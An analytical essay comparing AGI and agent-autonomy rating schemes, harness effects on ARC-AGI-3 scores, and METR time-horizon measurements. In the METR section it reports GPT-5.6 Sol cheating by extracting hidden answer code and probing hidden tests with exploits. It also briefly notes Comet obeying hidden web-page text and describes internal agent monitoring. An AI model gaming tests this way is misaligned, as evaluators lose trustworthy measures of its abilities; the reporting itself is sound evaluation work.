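Suppose a company builds three products on one model. In the first, a user types questions into a chat window and the model answers in text, without tools. In the second, a programmer reports a bug to a coding assistant, which works out a fix, edits the files and asks before it runs each command. The third is an agent that starts work whenever a customer reports a bug, then writes, tests and installs a fix without asking anyone. Under the published definitions, they come out roughly like this:

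| Set-up | DeepMind | Feng and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 2: Consultant | 1: Operator | Simple processor |
| Coding assistant | 2: Consultant, or 3: Collaborator | 4: Approver | Fully autonomous agent |
| Unattended agent | 5: Agent, by the short definition | 5: Observer | Fully autonomous agent |

The model's capability level is the same in every row. A model rated Emerging AGI in the chat window keeps that rating when it runs unattended.

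The coding assistant is the hardest to place. Morris and colleagues give code-generating models as an example of a consultant, but an assistant that agrees on goals and tasks with the programmer as an equal would be a collaborator. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the need for approval doesn't determine the level, because an operator-level agent also waits for approval before carrying out an action it has suggested. This assistant is level 4 because it plans the fix itself and involves the programmer only to sign off on commands. If the programmer made the plan and the assistant only completed lines of code, it would be level 1.

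Mitchell and colleagues' table puts the assistant at the top level because it writes and runs new code. But elsewhere in the paper, they describe full autonomy as running self-written code "beyond predefined constraints". An approval prompt is arguably such a constraint, which would move the assistant down to the multi-step agent level. They also say that higher levels involve less input from the user and less code from the developer. The coding assistant meets only the second condition, since the model writes the code but a person stays closely involved.

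The two scales can rank a pair of products in opposite orders. An agent that files invoices all night with nobody involved, using five functions a developer wrote, would be level 5 for Feng and colleagues, above the coding assistant. On the Hugging Face scale it would be only a multi-step agent, because it can't write new functions, so by the table's wording it would rank below the assistant. The Hugging Face order is probably more useful to someone worried about what a program could do if it went wrong. Feng and colleagues' order is better for judging whether a person would have a chance to stop it first.

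Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which can be another AI. An agent that takes detailed instructions from a second agent could be level 1 on their scale even if no person were involved. A low level therefore guarantees human control only when the user is human.

### Real products that share a model family

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies Feng's levels to products on the market. It covers 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. Nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

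Two products that use OpenAI's models are rated quite differently. ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for a user, ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. HubSpot's Breeze, a service for building business agents, supports only OpenAI models. It is rated at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing an agent and at level 5 when the finished agent runs automatically, for example after a change in a database. The two products may use different versions of GPT, so the comparison doesn't exactly match the three-product example, but the approval settings and triggers are enough to explain the difference in ratings.

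Breeze is rated at a higher level than ChatGPT Agent but isn't necessarily more powerful. Its agents work mostly inside a company's own databases and tools, while ChatGPT Agent can act on the open web. Breeze also requires approval by default, so its level depends partly on the customer's settings.

The level can vary within a single product too. Staufer and colleagues put an ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research", a feature that prepares long reports, at levels 3 to 5. They worry that users of an interface with such a wide range may not expect a request to trigger real actions. Any single level for the whole product would hide this risk.

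All these ratings come from public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues did not test performance. Breeze's Level 5 rating therefore means that its agents can run without human involvement, but is not evidence that they do their work well.

### What "agent" means

DeepMind uses "Agent" for its fifth and highest autonomy level, while OpenAI uses it for the third of its five stages. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's term means a system that can spend several days acting for a user. A claim that "agents have arrived" could therefore mean that AI has reached the top of DeepMind's scale or the middle of OpenAI's.

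Companies use the word "agent" far more loosely than either scheme does. Mitchell and colleagues found it applied to everything from customer-support systems that take many steps to programs that answer a single prompt. Staufer and colleagues were stricter, and included a product in their index only if it had at least level 2 autonomy, could make three tool calls in a row by itself, and had permission to change things on a computer, among other criteria. A product that works for only a few minutes could meet that standard, so inclusion in the index doesn't show that a product belongs in OpenAI's third stage.

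OpenAI's definition is also ambiguous about time. "Several days" could mean that the system works on one job for days, finishes a job that would take a person days, or stays in operation for days. Under the third reading, an agent that spends ten seconds on each new email could qualify. That reading is presumably wrong, because simple email filters would then have been at stage three for decades. A developer would need to publish results on long jobs to show that a product meets either of the other two. Only nine of the 30 agents in the index came with any capability benchmarks, and those measured computer use or coding.

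DeepMind's top level is harder still to demonstrate. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 agent acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, is at levels 4 to 5 in the index because it works by itself once a user has given it a task. But security researchers found in 2025 that Comet could treat hidden text on a malicious web page as commands. That is strong evidence that Comet isn't a level 5 agent in DeepMind's sense, though it doesn't lower Comet's level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

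The two scales conflict over asking for help. An agent on DeepMind's scale has to know when to consult a person, while a level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale has no way to do so. An assistant that worked alone for a month and then sensibly asked its owner about an unusual payment could be level 5 on DeepMind's scale but would be level 4 on Feng and colleagues'.

This difference probably explains an apparent contradiction between two surveys. Lassiter and Bent, citing other researchers, write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues list several products that reach level 5. Both surveys can be right if Lassiter and Bent mean something like DeepMind's agent. Fully autonomous agents, as Feng and colleagues define them, were already on sale in 2025.

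### The same model with two harnesses

A capability result can also change with the model's harness, the software around it that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

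The first, the Standard harness, is a minimal interface that works the same way for every developer's models. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep during a game. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

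ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much reasoning the model does, and published the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
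| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the Adapter. When both use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Adapter. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

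Constantin's title overstates the case, however. OpenAI had tried similar features in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% with OpenAI's. If a good harness were enough, Sol would have come much closer to 99.9%. Astra's result needed both a stronger model and a harness that let it use its earlier reasoning.

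OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold improvement, but Sol's higher score, 38.3%, is almost five times its lower one, 7.8%. OpenAI may have measured the improvement from a different starting score or on a different set of games. The discrepancy makes it harder to tell how much the harness contributed, though Astra leads by a wide margin either way.

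The choice of harness can also decide which developer appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, well above Sol's official score but below the score OpenAI obtained. Constantin criticizes a similar comparison that spread after Astra's release, which set Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter harness against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but well short of a full score.

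### Rating models or whole systems

Burnell and colleagues recommend rating the whole system, including any built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become less practical, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. GPT-5, with its router and several models, already poses this problem. They also argue that a score for the model alone wouldn't represent what people use.

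Safety is another reason to rate systems, because dangerous behavior can come from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as its model, as Staufer and colleagues point out. Yet only four of the 30 agents in their index had a safety report about the agent itself. Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's maximum autonomy level for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Adding a new tool could void the certificate.

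Burnell and colleagues also give the main argument against counting the harness, which is that the same model would become more intelligent whenever someone built better software around it. That is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. When a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

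The calculator comparison is less convincing for Astra, because the Adapter doesn't solve any part of the games. It mostly lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. People remember why they made their last move, and would surely do worse if they had to rely on a few notes, so in this respect the Adapter brings the test closer to how people play. Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that condensing a long conversation is another workaround for weak memory. This is a fair objection to treating 99.9% as proof of human-like memory, but Astra still had to work out the rules of each game.

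A harness designed for a specific test is much harder to defend. The technology blog Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness tuned to particular public games. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, would ban harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allow general settings available to all of a developer's customers. He accepts that this may make comparisons between developers uneven, and asks for clear reporting of settings and costs.

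Chollet's rule seems right for a capability rating. Customers can use the general settings, so leaving them out would understate what the model can do, while results from a harness built for one test are little guide to performance on other tasks. A common harness is still useful for comparing models from different developers, but it can favor some models over others. The official harness put Sol at a disadvantage by discarding reasoning it could have used. ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because it thinks they answer different questions. AGI ratings could make the same distinction by listing the harness and effort setting next to the model.

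### Anthropic's share of work at each level

In September 2026, Anthropic tried another way to describe a system with several autonomy levels, publishing an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does at each level. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

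Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. By subtraction, more than 64% was at AL3.

These shares contain information that a single level would lose. A rater who used the level Claude reached on most of the work would choose AL3 for August, and one who used the highest level it reached would choose AL4. If the AL4 share was already above zero in February, the second rater might have chosen AL4 then too and missed the increase.

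The index describes how one company uses Claude, rather than rating a model. The 26% could have grown because the models improved, Anthropic built better harnesses, or employees became more willing to delegate. A hospital using the same version of Claude could have a very different distribution. The shares also depend on how Anthropic divides and weights its work, since a small bug fix and a month-long experiment might each count as one task.

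Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Until outsiders can check the records, the rise from under 1% to 26% is more convincing evidence of the direction of change than of its exact size.

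The line between AL4 and AL5 also depends on what counts as supervision. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, about 50 of which went to people. Employees presumably also check the work they assign. But if an employee only glances at the finished result, a strict rater could call the work AL5 in practice, even though it is officially AL4.

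## How the raters reached their verdicts

Anthropic's index draws on records of actual work, though outsiders can't check them. Many placements on AGI scales rest on less evidence, and the most careful procedure Google DeepMind has proposed has not yet produced a placement.

### Verdicts without a test

Morris and colleagues call their ratings approximate and say that unambiguous ratings will require a standardized set of tasks. They chose not to propose that set because the work is complex and they want people from many organizations and disciplines to take part. To support rating the language models of 2023 as Emerging, they give four examples of tasks but no test scores.

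Their rating of the image generator DALL-E 2 has slightly more support. They rated it below Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. Another person could follow that reasoning, though it doesn't produce a percentile.

An expert's estimate can still be right. The Emerging level is so wide that a rough judgement was probably enough to place the chatbots of 2023 in it. The same method would be much less reliable for a model close to the Competent level, because the rater would need to know the share of tasks on which the model matched the median skilled adult.

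OpenAI's placements are harder to assess because the company published no test for either of them. It gave its stage-one rating at a staff meeting, which the press reported, and Sam Altman announced o1's move to stage two at public events. OpenAI's staff knew the models better than any outsider did, so their claims are some evidence, but the company had a commercial interest in the ratings and outsiders have to take them on trust. Axios suspected in 2024 that AI companies might be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. The suspicion was fair, because OpenAI defined stage two loosely.

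### How to grade one domain of the percentage score

Hendrycks and colleagues give a second rater much more to work with. They describe tasks instead of supplying an automatic test, and anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the answers. On-the-spot reasoning, their domain for new problems, has 10 points:

| Skill | Test | Cut-off | Points | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0, logic puzzles in words | 86% correct | 2 | 2 |
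| Induction | Raven's matrices, described in words and shown as images | in each format, 50th percentile for 1 point and 90th for 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | FANToM and ToMBench, questions about what people know or believe | 87.5% and 85.4% correct | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | Natural Plan and PlanBench BlocksWorld | 90% correct on each | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | fewer than 15 errors | 1 | 0 |

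One theory-of-mind question describes a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold (the correct answer is no). A planning problem asks for a 14-day trip through London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that uses only direct flights and leaves time to meet a friend in Bucharest. In the card-sorting test, the hidden sorting rule changes without warning, and the model has to work out the new one.

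For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of matrix puzzles, one in words and one in images, and average the model's percentile across them. The published score doesn't show whether GPT-5 earned its 2 points out of 4 by getting one point on each set or full marks on one and none on the other. If it got full marks on the word puzzles and none on the images, the weakness would be in its vision rather than its reasoning.

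The cut-offs also hide a lot of variation. A model gains a point by rising from the 49th to the 50th percentile on the matrices, but nothing more by rising from there to the 89th. The memory retrieval domain has an even harsher rule for made-up answers. A model gets 4 points if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and otherwise gets none, whether its rate is 6% or 60%.

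This helps explain how GPT-4 could get zero for on-the-spot reasoning after Bubeck and colleagues had seen it solve new problems. A model could answer 85% of the deduction questions correctly, reach the 49th percentile on the matrices, narrowly miss every other cut-off and still score 0 out of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-4's ability in this domain negligible, so GPT-4 probably didn't come that close. But they publish the points without the underlying test results, so readers can't check.

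Chance can also determine whether a model earns a point. Suppose a model would get 84% of all possible deduction questions right, just below the cut-off, and a grader tests it on 100 of them. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.84 × 0.16), or about 3.7. The model has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring 86% or more and earning both points. With 1,500 questions, that chance falls to about 2%.

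### Where the grader has to judge

A model that scores above the cut-off doesn't always earn the points. For deduction and adaptation, Hendrycks and colleagues call the listed result sufficient, as long as the model hasn't memorized the answers and the result holds up in further checks. They suggest rewording the questions or trying similar ones, but don't say how far the score must drop before the model loses its points. For theory of mind and planning, they call the listed scores necessary, which leaves the grader to decide what else the model must show.

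At least 30 of the scheme's 100 points have no numerical cut-off. These include all 10 points for speed, the 3 for generating images and video, the 3 for a natural-sounding voice, and most of the points for fluency and long-term memory storage. Up to 11 of GPT-5's 57 points come from this group. Some of these judgements are easy. For example, a model that takes a minute to say "hello" is plainly slower than a person. Others, such as whether a voice sounds natural, depend on the grader's taste.

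Graders have to test long-term memory storage in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one example, a user asks the model to always use the Oxford comma and checks whether it still does so after a week's worth of other experiences. Some chatbots save notes about their users. One grader might treat those notes as part of the system and award the point, while another might treat them as an external tool and withhold it.

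### DeepMind's 2026 protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure that would remove much of this guesswork. It has three steps:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each of ten mental faculties. The tasks should be held out, meaning that they stay private so that developers can't train on them. They should also target particular abilities and vary in difficulty and format, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
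2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
3. Calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty, and state how uncertain each figure is.

The ten faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

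Burnell and colleagues trace the uncertainty to three main sources. Badly written prompts or too narrow a set of tasks can distort a result. A task may not measure the intended faculty, for example because the system has already seen the answers. And a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, so a single run may be misleading.

The raters treat a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness. This standard is demanding because, if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but probably still well below half. A system that failed this standard could therefore have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

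There is no known published profile of a real model. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. They don't think existing tests are good enough to profile a real one, because many of the good tests are public and areas such as attention and social cognition have large gaps. DeepMind started a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to help fill these gaps. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 prize pool for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on June 1, 2026. New tests would help with the method's first step, but someone would still have to recruit the people for the second.

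*Gubernaut* (2026) describes an add-on controller for language-model agents. It classifies what the controller contributes to each of the ten faculties, but does not compare the agent with a human sample. Seven of the faculties have no measured result. For example, the paper makes no claim about reasoning and problem solving because those abilities come from the underlying model.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

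Even careful measurement requires judgement. The research organization METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measurement doesn't assign models to levels, but it shows how much a scoring choice can matter.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

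| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure for the same model is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

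The estimates vary so much partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model honestly solves one of those five, honestly fails two and cheats on the other two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the grader discards the two attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above half, so the scoring of two attempts could determine whether the model's time horizon appears to extend past 16 hours.

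The choice can also change which model ranks higher. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. Sol ranks below Mythos Preview if its result is 11.3 hours and probably above it if its result is 270 hours.

METR's usual rule seems the best of the three for someone who wants to know what work the model can be trusted to finish. It may understate Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Counting the exploits as successes credits Sol with a real skill that the tasks aren't supposed to measure. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks.

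METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

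### How placements change in retelling

Readers often learn of a rating secondhand, and the secondhand account can be wrong. Morris and colleagues gave the leading language models two ratings, Emerging AGI overall and Competent Narrow AI for some tasks. Krakauer, however, reports that they rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI".

The word "genuine" makes Krakauer's claim partly defensible, since an Emerging AGI falls short of many earlier definitions of AGI. But that would be his own view of DeepMind's scheme, and he presents it as DeepMind's finding. The mistake doesn't affect his statistical analysis, which uses benchmark scores rather than DeepMind's levels.

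Read alone, Krakauer's summary suggests that DeepMind denied ChatGPT was any kind of AGI, while The Decoder's 2023 headline suggests that DeepMind called it an emerging AGI. Both articles describe the same table. Shortened definitions also mislead readers. For example, Axios's wording of OpenAI's third stage left out the several days of work.

### What a second rater could repeat

OpenAI described no procedure for its placements, so nobody outside the company can repeat them. A second rater could use DeepMind's definitions to make a new estimate for the 2023 models, but could not rerun the original assessment. Even if both raters chose Emerging, that level is so wide that their agreement would mean little.

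A second rater could reproduce much of the percentage score by running the named tests for deduction, theory of mind and planning and applying the same cut-offs. The induction result is harder to reproduce because the matrices are private. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but outsiders have to use different puzzles. Giving an independent auditor access to the private matrices, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for their own tasks, would largely solve this problem.

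METR's three values are repeatable in a narrower sense. Someone with the records of Sol's attempts could apply each rule and recalculate the time horizon, but might disagree with METR about whether a particular attempt was cheating.

No known study measures how closely independent raters agree on any of the three level schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, and they don't report having two people grade the same model separately.

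Such a study would need to compare individual grades as well as totals. Suppose two graders each pass a model on 80 of 100 equally weighted tasks but agree on only 90 of the 100. Their totals are identical, even though they disagree about ten tasks. They would also agree fairly often by luck. If each passed 80% of the tasks at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

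κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Without a study that measures this agreement, nobody knows whether a gap of a few points between two models' percentage scores comes from the models or the graders. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much harder to attribute to the graders, particularly in mathematics, where most questions have a single correct answer.

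## How ratings change while the model stays the same

A model's rating can change over months or years while the model stays the same. Such a change is a re-rating, and so is a first rating given long after a model's release. Re-ratings have four main causes: raters score a model late, revise the scheme, correct a measurement error, or replace a test that has become too easy. The cause matters because a corrected error means the old rating was wrong, while a revised scheme can leave both ratings right by their own standards.

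### GPT-4's late score

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27% in October 2025, 31 months after its release. Nobody had given it a higher percentage before, so the score did not lower an earlier rating. Scoring GPT-4 late also let the same team rate it and GPT-5 on the same tasks, which makes the two scores easier to compare than if different people had produced them years apart.

The drawback is that the team already knew what GPT-5 could do when they designed the scale. They took the ten domains from psychology, which limited their freedom, but they still had to choose tasks, weights and cut-offs. In reading and writing, for example, GPT-4 got full marks for writing but 2 points out of 3 for reading and 1 out of 3 for English usage. Hendrycks and colleagues partly blame its small context window for its trouble with long documents. A scale drawn up in March 2023 might well have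 used shorter documents.

Hindsight doesn't always favor the newer model. The ten points for long-term memory storage lower both scores, because neither model earned any of them.

Someone rating a model long after its release also needs access to the right version. When METR updated its time horizons in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023. Their horizons were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on METR's old tasks, but 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on the new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues label their model "GPT-4 (2023)", which fits either version.

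### Revised versions of a scheme

DeepMind renamed level 4 from Virtuoso to Exceptional without changing its standard, so Deep Blue and AlphaGo keep the same rating under a new label. In a footnote to the September 2025 version, Morris and colleagues explain that the new name describes the level better. The only risk is that a reader who sees "Virtuoso AGI" in one article and "Exceptional AGI" in another will take them for two levels.

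The parts that Morris and colleagues did not change are more likely to mislead readers. The revision keeps its 2023 examples, so the statement that no public system had reached Competent AGI "at the time of writing" could refer to 2023 or 2025. Dating the definitions and the ratings separately would have made the year clear.

GPT-5's score has also changed slightly, from 58% in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper to 57% in the current one. The extra point apparently came from working memory, which the first version's summary put at 5 points. GPT-5's results in that domain add up to 4 points (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combining the senses).

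GPT-5's abilities and the definition of AGI stayed the same between the two versions of the paper. But a reader who sees GPT-5 rated 58% in one article and 57% in another can't tell whether the writers disagree or read different versions.

### Three time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR revised its time horizon for the model twice within a few months. METR's first estimate was 289 minutes (about 4.8 hours). In January 2026 it published a new estimate of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours), and in March it fixed a mistake that affected every model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, gives about 4.9 hours.

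| Estimate | Tasks | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes |
| January 2026 | 228 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| After the March 2026 fix | 228 | about 294 minutes | about 162 to 624 minutes |

For January's estimate, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, a widely used alternative.

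METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with both programs, so we can roughly separate the effects of the two changes. Switching to Inspect lowered the result from 289 to 270 minutes, and switching to the new tasks raised it from 270 to 320. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, so some of the movement may be chance.

The intervals improved more than the estimates did. In its first announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR warned that the old suite had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit and said it would be surprised by a true horizon of 20 hours or more. The new suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, and the top of the interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12. But people had completed only five of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the rest are estimates.

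The estimated horizons of other models changed much more. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 61 times as long on the new ones. As a result, the estimated doubling time of horizons for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity. January's update therefore partly revised the scheme and partly corrected the earlier estimates.

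### The March 2026 fix

The fix in March was a correction in the strict sense. METR draws a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of a task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's program included a penalty for large values of β, when it should have simply chosen the h and β that best fit the results. The penalty made every curve a little too flat.

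A strong model completes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve drops to 50% near the longest tasks, where there are few results to fit it to. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty that flattens the curve cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to about 294, or roughly 8%.

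The mistake had a different effect on a stricter measure, the 80% horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The formula for it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve makes it shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in the original results. Metavert now gives about 49 minutes, after two re-ratings that together left Opus 4.5's 50% horizon almost unchanged. Together with the 50% horizons, these figures imply that β rose from about 0.58 to 0.77, though the new tasks account for some of that.

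The corrected method still gives some odd results. When METR changed the records of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next model, to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve flatter, which lengthened the horizon. Most of the other reasonable curves METR tried also gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, though generally within the confidence intervals.

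Fithian (2026) questions the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems, he finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, time horizons can make early models' progress between 2 and 30 minutes look faster than it was.

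### When a test becomes too easy

A test reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The organization that runs it then usually brings out a harder version, and a model that did well on the old one can suddenly look weak. The three versions of ARC-AGI are the clearest example:

| Version | Introduced | What the test-taker does | Notable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
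| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | works out the rule behind colored grids | 87.5% for the o3 preview, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | solves harder grid puzzles | 3.0% for o3, May 2025; 24.03% for the winner of the 2025 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | plays unfamiliar games without instructions | 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, July 2026; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Astra's score is from the Standard harness. Models released since o3 have beaten o3's scores on both grid tests, so the first two rows show how the sequence developed rather than the current records.

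The released version of o3, at medium reasoning, scored 53% on the first test and about 3% on the second. Both scores are valid, but the second test's puzzles are much harder for AI. Anyone who had treated the first score as a general measure of o3's ability to handle new problems would have had to lower that estimate a great deal. A comparison of o3 with GPT-4 on the first test would still hold.

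Passing a retired version of a test still shows that a system can do those tasks and has improved on systems that couldn't. GPT-4 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, so o3's result was a real advance even if the test now looks easy. A failure is also informative, perhaps more so as more models pass the test.

The later a model passes a test, the weaker the evidence of its ability, because the puzzles and solutions have had more time to spread online. METR has checked for this problem in its own suite, where about 15% of the tasks are public. Removing these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimization problem that several of them contain, which is plausible because it also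 does well on similar problems elsewhere.

As with ARC-AGI-1, models have approached the limit of what METR's suite can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated" weeks after its release. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that to find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

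METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

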